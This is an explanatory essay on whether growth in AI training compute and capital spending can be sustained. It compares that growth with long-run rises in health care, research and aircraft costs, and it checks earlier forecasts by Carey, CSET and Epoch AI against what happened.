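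Spending has not slowed like this since then. OpenAI's compute bill is set to triple in 2026, and investors agreed to finance about $50 billion of chips and data centres for Anthropic when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion, without waiting for each expansion to prove worthwhile. Construction times are harder to avoid, though Epoch AI noted that xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when 1–2 years is more typical. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI acknowledged that the delay per tenfold increase might be only a few months, but still expected a slowdown.

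The delay applies to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought that for a year or two, developers could still make training runs five times larger each year by devoting a greater share of their chips to those runs.

On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman said they expected the largest training run by 2030 to use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the compute of Grok 4. Edelman thought that growth had probably already dropped below fivefold a year and would fall to between 2.5-fold and threefold once developers stopped lengthening their runs. At threefold growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2030. It would get there in spring 2031 at 2.5-fold growth and in late 2028 at fivefold growth.

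Edelman also suggested, as an approximate rule of thumb, that investors will put in roughly ten times what AI currently earns. By that rule, capex is already near its limit, at about nine times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But their revenue has been growing much faster than capex, so the limit is rising too.

### What slower compute could do to AI's abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay advances in what AI can do. They measured ability by the "time horizon" developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months.

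The model in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use that compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E. The constants β and λ are positive, and a larger β means further improvements become harder to find as algorithms get better.

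When experimental compute grows steadily, A ends up growing λ/β times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A slowdown in compute therefore holds back both the training runs and the search for better algorithms. Since compute and the time horizon have both grown at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, so does growth in the time horizon.

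They tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. Within a family, a tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes but flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they did not consider the evidence decisive.

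The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and extends the 2029–2030 growth rate into later years. It assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving as it has since 2018. Under these assumptions, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed.

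OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held after compute growth reverted to 1.53-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every 20 months instead of every seven.

In one variation on the model, each further increase in compute helps less, as the flattening for the largest models may indicate, and the delay to a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven. A second variation, which counts researchers as well as compute, makes little difference. Halving compute growth would then reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, provided the number of human researchers kept growing as before.

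The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems could do enough research to speed up progress without more compute. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown. METR also thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining wait for AI that can complete one-month tasks.

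## Why can a slow rise in a spending share last for decades when a fast one cannot?

US health spending rose from 5.0% of GDP in 1960 to 18.0% in 2024, so its share grew by an average of 2.0% a year for 64 years. In the earlier example, where compute grows fourfold a year, AI's share of output grows 2.61-fold a year. At that pace, the same rise would take 16 months.

The official figures come from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes. The 2024 share appears in CMS's *Historical* (2026). Earlier amounts, in current dollars, appear in CDC's *Gross domestic product, national health expenditures, per capita amounts, percent distribution*, and give these growth rates:

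| Period | Health spending growth a year | GDP growth a year | Health share at the end | Growth of the share a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 10.6% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| 1970–1980 | 13.1% | 10.3% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| 1980–1990 | 10.9% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 6.6% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| 2000–2009 | 6.9% | 3.8% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| 2009–2016 | 4.2% | 3.7% | 17.9% | 0.5% |

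In none of these periods did health spending outgrow the economy by more than 3.5 percentage points a year.

The rise has also stopped for long stretches. Health spending's share of US GDP was 17.2% in 2010 and 17.5% in 2019, according to Conversable Economist's *US health care expenditures* (2025). It jumped to 19.7% in the first year of the pandemic, according to revised figures in Hardiman's *National health expenditures, 2024* (2026), and was back at about 17.3% two years later. The rise has since resumed. Health spending grew 7.2% in 2024 while GDP grew 5.3%, and CMS projects that the share will reach 18.7% in 2026 and 20.6% in 2034, according to CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*.

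Extending the 3% yearly rise of the 2000s from 2010 onwards would have given a forecast share of 26% in 2024, which is 1.4 times the actual figure. That error took 14 years to build up. If a share growing 2.61-fold a year stopped rising, a forecast that assumed continued growth would be too high by the same factor within five months.

### When one item takes all the growth

Spending on one item can rise without anything else shrinking, as long as the economy grows enough to pay for the increase. Write a for the item's share of output, and, as before, g and s for the yearly growth factors of output and of the item's spending. Over a year,

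increase in output = (g − 1) × output

increase in spending on the item = a × (s − 1) × output

The item takes all of the economy's growth when these two amounts are equal, at a share of

a* = (g − 1) / (s − 1)

This is output growth divided by the item's own growth. Below that share, spending on everything else can still expand. Above it, something else has to shrink. With output growing 3% a year, the threshold depends heavily on how fast the item grows:

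| Item | Growth a year | Share now | Part of the economy's growth it takes | Threshold | Time until it gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health care, if spending grows 5% | 5% | 18% | 30% | 60% | 63 years |
| AI capex at its recent pace | 70% | 0.8% | 18% | 4.3% | 3.4 years |
| AI capex if compute quadruples yearly | 168% | 0.8% | 44% | 1.8% | 10 months |

A world economy of $128 trillion growing 3% a year adds about $3.8 trillion annually. AI capex of $1 trillion growing 70% takes $0.7 trillion of that gain. If capex reached 10% of output, another 70% rise would take a further 7% of output. With output still growing 3%, the rest of the economy would have to shrink by more than 4% in one year.

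The threshold comes from bookkeeping, not an established law of economics. It assumes that the economy has no idle workers or factories. The United States had plenty of both when it entered the Second World War, which is why arms production could grow rapidly while consumer spending still rose. The threshold also treats output growth as fixed, although returns on the investment may raise it. Inflation makes a smaller difference. The 70% comes from company accounts in current dollars, and removing 3% inflation would lower it to 65% and raise the threshold to 4.6%.

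The squeeze could also start sooner, because data centres compete first with other investment, such as factories, housing and power stations. Total investment is about a quarter of world output. If that share stays the same, investment grows by just under $1 trillion a year, and a $0.7 trillion rise in AI capex uses almost three-quarters of the increase. If AI capex keeps growing at 70% a year, it would pass about 1.1% of world output in roughly eight months, and other investment would then have to start shrinking.

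### Why health care keeps taking a larger share

One explanation for slow rises like that of health care is the "cost disease", named after the economist William Baumol. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into two sectors. In the "progressive" sector, which includes most manufacturing, an hour of work produces more every year. In the "stagnant" sector, output per hour hardly grows, because the work itself is what the customer buys. A half-hour horn quintet takes five musicians a total of two and a half hours of labour, and playing it faster would make the performance worse.

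Wages have to rise at about the same rate in both sectors, or the stagnant one will lose its workers. If wages and productivity both rise 2% a year in a factory, its products cost no more to make. In a concert hall, where wages rise 2% and productivity stays the same, every performance costs 2% more each year.

Higher costs don't guarantee a larger share of spending, because customers may give up what has become too expensive. Baumol's extreme example was the large and stately house, which even the wealthy had largely stopped buying. The share rises when people keep buying the service anyway, as they do with medical care and education. If they go on buying the products of both sectors in a fixed proportion, the stagnant sector's share of all workers is

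share = K e^(rt) / (1 + K e^(rt))

Here r is yearly productivity growth in the progressive sector, t is time in years, and K is the starting ratio of workers in the stagnant sector to workers in the progressive one. Labour is the only cost in the model and everyone earns the same wage, so the formula also gives the stagnant sector's share of spending.

The share therefore grows at a yearly rate of r × (1 − share), where r is productivity growth. If productivity grows by 2% a year, the share of a very small sector grows by almost 2% a year, and that of a sector already at 50% grows by 1%. So the share can never grow faster than productivity, and its growth slows as it gets larger. In this model, the stagnant sector never accounts for all of the economy's growth. Factories keep producing more in total with fewer workers, though their output rises ever more slowly.

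US health care rose from 5% to 18% of spending in 64 years. A productivity gap of 2.2% a year would produce the same rise, which suggests that such a gap could explain it, but Americans also use more care than they used to. CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* attributes the fast growth of 2023 and 2024 mainly to greater use of services. In 2024, hospital spending rose 8.9% while hospital prices rose 3.4%.

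An explanation for the greater use comes from the Stanford economists Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, published in 2007. They asked how a person should divide an income between health spending h, which lengthens life, and other consumption c, which makes each year of life more enjoyable. In their basic model, lifetime wellbeing is the number of years lived multiplied by the enjoyment of each year. The best division satisfies

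h / c = η_h / η_c

where η_h is the percentage by which 1% more health spending lengthens life, and η_c is the percentage by which 1% more consumption raises the enjoyment of a year. As people get richer, η_c falls quickly. A third car adds little to the enjoyment of a year, while an extra year of life is worth as much as ever, or more.

For illustration, suppose η_h is 0.05 and η_c is 0.25. Health spending should then be a fifth of other consumption, or 17% of income. If other consumption doubles, Hall and Jones's formula for enjoyment lowers η_c to 0.11, and the best share for health rises to 31%. With income growing 2.3% a year, as in their projections, the doubling takes about 39 years, so the share grows by 1.6% a year.

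Hall and Jones's full model also allows for the diminishing returns of medicine, which lower η_h as spending rises. The best share of spending for 2050 is between 23% and 45%, and above 30% in most versions. But in the version where extra consumption loses its appeal most slowly, the best share falls over time. When Hall and Jones extended health spending into the future to estimate the value people place on life, they also had to assume that it would eventually grow no faster than income, since otherwise the share would pass 100%.

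The evidence for Hall and Jones's explanation is mixed. Health care has taken a rising share in virtually every advanced country, despite very different ways of paying for it, so the peculiarities of American insurance can't be the whole cause. But within the United States, people's health spending rises less than proportionally with their incomes. Hall and Jones suspected that insurance hides the effect by limiting what individuals can choose.

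Actual spending has stayed fairly close to the path they thought desirable. They measured health care as a share of consumption plus government purchases, which together make up about 85% of US GDP, so the 2024 figure is roughly 20% on their measure. A steady climb from 15.4% in 2000 to 30% in 2050 would have reached 21% by 2024.

Baumol argued that society could afford to spend a much larger share of its income on health care. In an article for Policy Options, drawn from a 2012 book, he projected from recent trends that health care would rise from 15% of the average person's income in 2005 to 62% in 2105. The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease* explains that this need not be alarming, because the economy would also be eight times as large by then. The remaining 38% would buy 3.6 times as much of everything else as the 85% did in 2005.

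The argument only just holds to the end of the century. An eightfold increase in output over a hundred years is growth of 2.1% a year, and health spending in the projection grows about 3.6% a year. At those rates, spending on everything else would start to fall once health care passed 59% of output, around 2101. If the same rates continued, nothing would remain for everything else by about 2139.

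Politics could stop the rise much earlier. Federal, state and local governments pay for 48% of US health care, by Hardiman's figures. If they still paid that share when health care took 62% of income, they would need about 30% of all income for health care alone. But as Conversable Economist points out, every dollar of health spending is somebody's income, and the people who earn it can be expected to resist cuts.

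Neither explanation applies to the rise in AI spending. The cost disease makes a service more expensive every year, but the amount of computing a dollar buys has been growing 49% a year, so a fixed amount of computing would take a shrinking share of output. Rising incomes can't explain it either, because AI capex is growing 23 times as fast as income, while health spending that grows 5% a year in an economy growing 3% is growing 1.7 times as fast. Companies are raising AI's share of output by buying far more computing each year because they expect future revenue, and they can revise that expectation much faster than a population's age, income or taste for medical care can change.

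### Research, the middle case

Scientific research grew faster than the economy for a long time, and people worried early on about where that would end. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, published the best-known warning in *Little Science, Big Science* in 1963. Whether Price counted journals, papers or scientists, science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the 1660s, The New York Review of Books reported that June. Scientific workers already made up about 2% of the American labour force, and research spending was about 2% of national output.

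Price reasoned that science couldn't grow by another two orders of magnitude, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). The figure of two comes from multiplying 2% by 100, which strictly gives two scientists per worker and ignores growth in the workforce. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years, so Price put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. The foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, gives a slower average pace of five orders of magnitude in three centuries, at which the same increase would take 120 years.

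Science would run out of money before it ran out of people. Price estimated that the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. If research spending started at 2% of national output, it would rise to 162% of that output. Price's own figure was more than double national output, which implies a starting share of about 2.5%.

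Price expected growth to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. The shortage of scientists and the unmanageable volume of papers in the early 1960s looked to him like signs that the levelling had begun. He also allowed that growth might swing up and down as it neared the ceiling, or that changed conditions might start a new curve from the top of the old one.

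This forecast failed for scientific papers. *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) calls it "enduring, yet ultimately incorrect". Price had thought that the world would soon use up its resources and talent for research, but scientists now report millions of discoveries a year (Baker and Powell, 2024, *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*). This is probably partly because the pool of talent grew. Price had already noticed that countries new to science were rising rapidly and were only beginning to draw on their populations.

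Others think the ceiling arrived when predicted. In *The Big Crunch*, the physicist Goodstein (1994) argued that science had stopped growing exponentially around 1970 and that scientists had been trying to ignore this ever since. Goodstein wrote mainly about careers and funding in the United States, whereas Baker and colleagues count papers worldwide, so the two conclusions are compatible.

Science kept growing without running out of money because its costs rose far more slowly than the square of the number of scientists. If costs had followed that rule and the number of scientists had kept doubling every 15 years, research spending would have grown 256-fold between 1963 and 2023. In an economy growing 3% a year, that would have raised research spending from 2% of output to 87%. The actual US share in the early 2020s was about 3.5%, according to the National Science Foundation.

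Economic growth may depend on a rising share of researchers. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Charles Jones, who later wrote the health spending paper with Hall, estimated how much growth depends on this. In Jones's model, living standards rise as researchers find ideas, and steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. In the long run, that number can grow only as fast as the population. Until then, a country can grow faster by educating people for longer and moving a larger share of its workforce into research.

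The share of US workers who were scientists and engineers in research and development roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, from about 0.25% to 0.75%. Jones attributed 80% of US growth in that period to rising education and research effort, and less than 20% to population growth.

The researchers' share grew by about 2.6% a year, and at that rate it would take another 190 years to reach 100%. But the rise has to end at some point, and in Jones's model most economic growth eventually ends with it. AI compute has a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. Reversion leaves less than a third of its fourfold growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

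*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates the research effort behind Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It divides chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers that spending could pay for. Keeping up the same pace of doubling took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Across the US economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but the growth it produced had not risen.

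Chip research grew 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year. In an economy growing 3% a year, spending that grows 7% a year could reach 43% of output before anything else had to shrink. Chip research began as a tiny part of the economy, so investors and governments could keep paying for more of it for decades. At the pace needed for fourfold compute growth, AI spending would rise 18-fold in less than three years.

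Chip makers have nevertheless found the two-year pace hard to sustain. Intel said in 2015 that its interval between generations had lengthened to about two and a half years.

The 1.53-fold growth that remains after reversion comes mostly from better chips, which have so far required ever more research. If research effort stopped rising and the relationship that Bloom and colleagues found continued, the growth rate of transistor density would halve in about 15 years. Even the slow growth after reversion therefore depends on a rise in research spending, which is slower than the rise in AI spending but also cannot last forever.

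### One aircraft and 600 billion employees

Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive, applied this kind of arithmetic to combat aircraft as a joke in *Augustine's Laws* in the early 1980s. The price of an aircraft had been quadrupling every ten years, or rising about 15% a year, while the US defence budget grew much more slowly. If both trends continued, the entire budget would buy a single aircraft in 2054.

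On that trend, a fighter that cost $30 million in 1984 would have had a successor costing $7.7 billion in 2024. An F-35, the main American fighter of the 2020s, costs very roughly $100 million. The trend ended about thirty years before it would have become impossible to sustain, partly because an air force needs more than one aircraft. Governments kept old fighters flying for longer and aimed to make new designs affordable.

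Augustine's trend lasted as long as it did because governments could pay more for each aircraft by buying fewer of them, so total spending on aircraft didn't have to rise as fast as the price. AI developers do something similar when they give their largest training run a growing share of their chips. Both approaches have a limit, because governments can't keep cutting the number of aircraft they buy and a training run can't use more than all of a developer's chips.

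A more recent extrapolation concerns the staff of AI companies. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, collected employee numbers from company statements, news reports and market research firms, and extended the trends "recklessly", in their own description:

| | Growth a year | Employees in 2025 | July 2030 | July 2033 | July 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0-fold | 7,400 | 210,000 | 1.8 million | 32 billion |
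| Anthropic | 2.4-fold | 2,300 | 160,000 | 2.4 million | 600 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.4-fold | 6,700 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 8 million |

The 2047 date comes from a survey of AI researchers that gave even odds of human-level AI by then. Anthropic would employ everyone on Earth by around the end of 2042, and less than five years later it would need more than sixty times the world's population.

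The figures for 2033 are large but possible, since Walmart already employs 2.1 million people. At the same growth rate, the company would be impossibly large a decade later. The trend must therefore end at some point, but the absurd figure for 2047 is not evidence that it will end soon. Heninger and Kidd expected no hard limit on hiring before 2033.

The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the data, because eight years of compounding turn modest differences in growth rates into very large differences in headcount. Epoch AI relied on media reports of staff numbers and left out the market research firms' estimates. In its data, headcount grew 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. At those rates, OpenAI would have 180,000 employees by 2033, a tenth of the first estimate, and Anthropic would have 9.4 million, four times the first estimate.

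If Anthropic's growth continued, it would run out of money to raise long before it ran out of people to hire. Heninger and Kidd found that the total capital the company had raised was growing 3.5-fold a year, from about $30 billion in 2025. At that rate, the total would reach $520 trillion by July 2033, more than the world's wealth of roughly $500 trillion, while the company's staff would still be about the size of Walmart's.

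## How have earlier counts of this kind turned out?

Earlier forecasters were right that the growth they studied could not last, but they often misjudged how fast spending would grow afterwards. The debate began because compute was growing tenfold a year. That growth stopped when the most expensive training run had cost about a million dollars, roughly fourteen doublings below the lowest ceiling in the forecasts that followed, so its end is no evidence that a spending ceiling can stop compute growth.

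Four forecasts derived a date from a ceiling. Carey in 2018 and CSET in January 2022 extended the tenfold trend. Later in 2022, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with slower growth. Ben Cottier then extrapolated dollar costs directly in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). In the table, semicolons separate alternative assumptions and the dates they lead to:

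| Forecast | Growth a year | Hardware gain a year | Starting cost | Ceiling | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | compute 10.8-fold | 1.21 to 1.78 | $10 million | $20 billion; $200 billion | 2022–23; 2023–24 |
| CSET, 2022 | compute 11.5-fold | none; 1.19; 1.41 | $450 million | US GDP | June 2026; November 2026; May 2027 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | compute 4-fold | 1.21; 1.39; 1.78 | probably $10 million | probably $200 billion | 2030; 2034; 2040 |
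| Epoch AI, 2023, plain extrapolation | cost 3.1-fold | about 1.3, already included | $3.27 million | $233 billion | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, 2023, adjusted | cost 1.6-fold | already included | $380 million in 2025 | $233 billion | 2040 |

### The tenfold trend stopped early

The debate began in 2018 with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute used to train well-known AI systems. AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained in 2012 on two graphics cards in under a week. Compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year.

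OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". (AI capex alone is now approaching that sum.) Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected five more years of the trend with hardware that already existed. Carey called this a bold prediction. By Carey's count, companies would have dropped out by the end of those five years, and the US government could have kept going for only about one more year.

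Carey's starting cost was a rough estimate. AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost about $35 million at the public price for renting Google's chips. Carey assumed Google's own costs were a tenth of that, allowed for earlier experiments, and arrived at a total of up to $10 million.

The trend had already stopped. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days of compute. One petaFLOPS-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model of 2020, used 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. Compute had not quite doubled in over two and a half years, while the old trend would have multiplied it about 500-fold. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AlphaGo Zero's record for training cost stood for about four years. Compute should have grown more than 100,000-fold over Brockman's five years, but GPT-4, which came out near the end of them, used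 about 125 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum essay from March 2019, estimated that companies the size of Google could sustain the trend in AI compute growth for roughly 2.5 more years, until about autumn 2021. Its author lacked recent data and assumed that the trend had continued since AlphaGo Zero. He or she also suggested that companies might hold their research budgets steady, but acknowledged in a footnote that Amazon and Google were raising theirs. By the essay's figures, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $700 million in late 2019, whereas GPT-4 used twice that much compute and cost $40 million.

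OpenAI's data made growth look faster than it was because the trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, which Epoch AI later found had cost about 5,000 times as much as a typical notable system of its time. A trend that ends on such an outlier is a poor guide to what other developers will spend next.

### Why cheaper hardware bought so little time

In their CSET analysis, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser priced a petaFLOPS-day at about $450, on Google's chips running at full speed. On the old trend, training a model would take just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. They found that if the trend continued, a single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy, in October 2024, and as much as US GDP by June 2026.

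Cheaper computing hardly moved that last date. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of a model would pass US GDP five months later. If it doubled every two years, the delay would be eleven months. The reason becomes clear when growth is expressed in doubling times:

cost doubling time = 1 / (1 / compute doubling time − 1 / hardware doubling time)

A two-year hardware doubling takes little away from a 3.4-month compute doubling, but it matters more as compute growth slows:

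| Compute growth a year | Cost doubling time, no hardware gain | Computing per dollar doubles every 4 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5-fold (the old trend) | 3.4 months | 3.7 months | 4.0 months |
| 5-fold (training runs since 2020) | 5.2 months | 5.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 2.5-fold (all AI chips sold) | 9.0 months | 11.1 months | 14.4 months |

Spending would have to double about sixteen times to grow from $450 million to US GDP. At fivefold compute growth, the faster hardware gain would have added almost two years to the time that takes.

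Lohn and Musser also counted chips, with a similar result. They estimated, generously, that 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year. On the old trend, by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed all the accelerators in the world's data centres for three years. Ten times as many chips would have postponed this by only a year.

June and November 2026 have now passed. If costs have stayed on their recent trend, the largest training run costs about $2.5 billion, or roughly 1/13,000 of US GDP. This isn't evidence against Lohn and Musser's argument, because they used the absurd total to argue that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. They suspected it had already broken, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date.

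They came closer when they estimated GPT-4's training compute without using the trend line. GPT-4 did not exist yet, so they defined it as a model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters and applied OpenAI's published equations for efficient training. They estimated at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and a cost of about $200 million. GPT-4 actually used about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost very roughly $80 million at cloud prices. The old trend implied more than 80 times that much compute by the time GPT-4 was released.

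Their advice to policymakers has held up less well. They expected progress to depend on shifting partly from "more compute" to better algorithms and specialised applications, and they reported doubts about whether developers could spread training over many more chips. Yet between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, the compute of the largest known run grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2-fold a year. The tenfold trend had ended, but compute was still growing far faster than hardware gains alone could support.

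### The same count at fourfold growth

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI, kept Carey's method but used a different growth rate. In their larger set of models, compute had doubled every six months since 2010. They expected this growth to last about 8 more years (75% weight), 12 (20%) or 18 (5%), depending on hardware.

Using Carey's $10 million starting point and $200 billion ceiling closely reproduces these numbers. The count gives 8.3 years if computing becomes ten times cheaper every twelve years, 9.4 if that takes seven years, and 12.2 if it takes four. For specialised chips, Epoch AI added three years to the second figure and six to the third. Carey had found five to six years for the same ceiling, so slower compute growth accounts for most of the extra time in the most likely scenario.

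The reversion in these projections is gradual. The weight on the fast trend is

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 (R − 2022)²))

where t is the year and R the reversion date. Epoch AI described R as the moment when the fast trend and the old Moore's law trend count equally. The formula actually gives the fast trend a weight of 0.61 at that point, and the two become equal about 18% further on. An "eight-year" scenario therefore reaches the halfway point after 9.4 years, in 2031.

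None of the reversion dates has arrived, but the compute projections for 2025 can be checked. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run would use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. That was about right for the start of the year, since the first model in Epoch AI's data estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February. By July the projection was too low, as Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was 3.6 times the top of the range and close to the bottom of the range for 2030.

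The hardware assumption in the 75% scenario was also too pessimistic. The recent gain of 1.49-fold a year is a tenfold improvement in just under six years, between the rates in the two more optimistic scenarios. If hardware keeps improving at this rate, it leaves more time than the most likely scenario allowed, though compute growing fivefold instead of fourfold reduces that extra time.

### From compute to dollars

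Cottier's 2023 forecast in Epoch AI's report started from money. Cottier estimated the training cost of 124 systems by dividing their compute by the number of operations that a dollar's worth of graphics chips would perform, assuming that the chips ran at 35% of peak speed and lasted two years. Costs had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2009. The most expensive system was Google's Minerva, from June 2022, at $3.27 million. For the ceiling, Cottier took 1% of US GDP, as Cotra had:

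2022.5 + (11.37 − 6.51) / 0.49 ≈ 2032

Here 11.37 and 6.51 are the base-10 logarithms of the ceiling and the starting cost, and 0.49 is the yearly growth on the same scale.

The forecast for the largest systems was very different. Their costs had risen only 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which would put the $233 billion run in 2047. Cottier attributed much of the slow growth to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which came early in this series. AlphaGo Zero came last in OpenAI's series, so the same unusually expensive program made growth look too fast in the 2018 forecasts and too slow in Cottier's.

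Cottier's adjusted forecast combined a much higher starting cost, $380 million in 2025, with the slow growth rate. The resulting date was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. Part of the reasoning was that limits on companies' willingness to pay would greatly slow spending growth during the 2020s.

The plain extrapolation was too low almost immediately. It implies a record cost of about $7 million in March 2023, against $40 million for GPT-4. The adjusted starting cost gives a much closer estimate of about $480 million for July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared at an amortised cost of about $550 million. The slow growth rate looks doubtful, because it would put the record at $0.9 billion by now, compared with $2.5 billion on the recent cost trend. Jeetu Patel, president of the network equipment maker Cisco, has put the cost of training a frontier model at $3–5 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's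 *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, but this is only an executive's remark and may cover more than the final run.

In 2024, Epoch AI extrapolated again, this time without a ceiling. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports its median projection of $140 billion for the most expensive model by 2030. Each year, compute was growing fourfold and efficiency 1.3-fold, so costs roughly tripled. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the projection a "naive extrapolation". Meyer describes the sum as the hardware cost, but it can't be the full purchase price, because tripling the $800 million price of GPT-4's hardware every year would give well over $1 trillion by 2030.

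A slightly lower growth rate gives a much lower result. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* used growth of about 2.5-fold a year to project $60 billion by 2030 and nearly $6 trillion by 2035. At the 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, GPT-4's $40 million would grow to only about $15 billion by the start of 2030.

The data so far are not enough to distinguish between the two higher forecasts. Projecting each one back from the start of 2030 at its own growth rate gives a record training-run cost of $0.9–1.0 billion in July 2025. Grok 4 cost about $0.55 billion at amortised prices or $1.1 billion at rental prices.

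Cottier and colleagues made a shorter-term forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend line implied a cost of about $310 million at Grok 4's release date, and Grok 4 cost more than that. If anything, the forecast therefore looks low.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected the cost of models to rise faster than it did. In August 2023, he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025, Meyer reports. But OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs of all its released models in 2024, and Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on all its training and research compute in 2025. Amodei's figures fit events better if they refer to the price of the hardware.

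### Which inputs caused the errors

Carey's forecast shows how much each input mattered, because later estimates exist for most of them. With the arithmetic slip in the footnote corrected, the count puts the $20 billion ceiling 3.5 to 4.2 years after July 2018. Changing one input at a time moves that date as follows:

| Input | Carey's value | Replacement | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth a year | 10.8-fold | 4.2-fold | 2.6 to 4.6 years later |
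| Starting cost | $10 million | $0.6 million | 1.3 to 1.6 years later |
| Ceiling | $20 billion | $200 billion, for illustration | 1.1 to 1.3 years later |
| Hardware gain a year | 1.21 to 1.78 | 1.49 | under 5 months either way |

Compute growth was by far the largest source of error. The lower starting cost, from Cottier and colleagues, covers only AlphaGo Zero's final run, so the starting costs differ partly because they are defined differently.

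Most of the error in CSET's dates also comes from the growth rate and from a starting point taken from the trend line instead of a real model. If compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-3, which cost $1.65 million at CSET's prices, the cost of one model would pass US GDP in late 2030 without any hardware gain, or in 2033 if computing per dollar doubled every two years. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2022 projections, warned in 2023 that this could theoretically happen around the mid-2030s, according to Meyer.

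The main error so far in Cottier's plain extrapolation is the starting cost. GPT-4 cost five to six times what the line implied, or about a year and a half of growth. In the adjusted forecast, the growth rate matters much more. From $380 million in 2025, costs would reach $233 billion in 2032 if they rose 2.4-fold a year, or in 2030 if they rose 3.5-fold.

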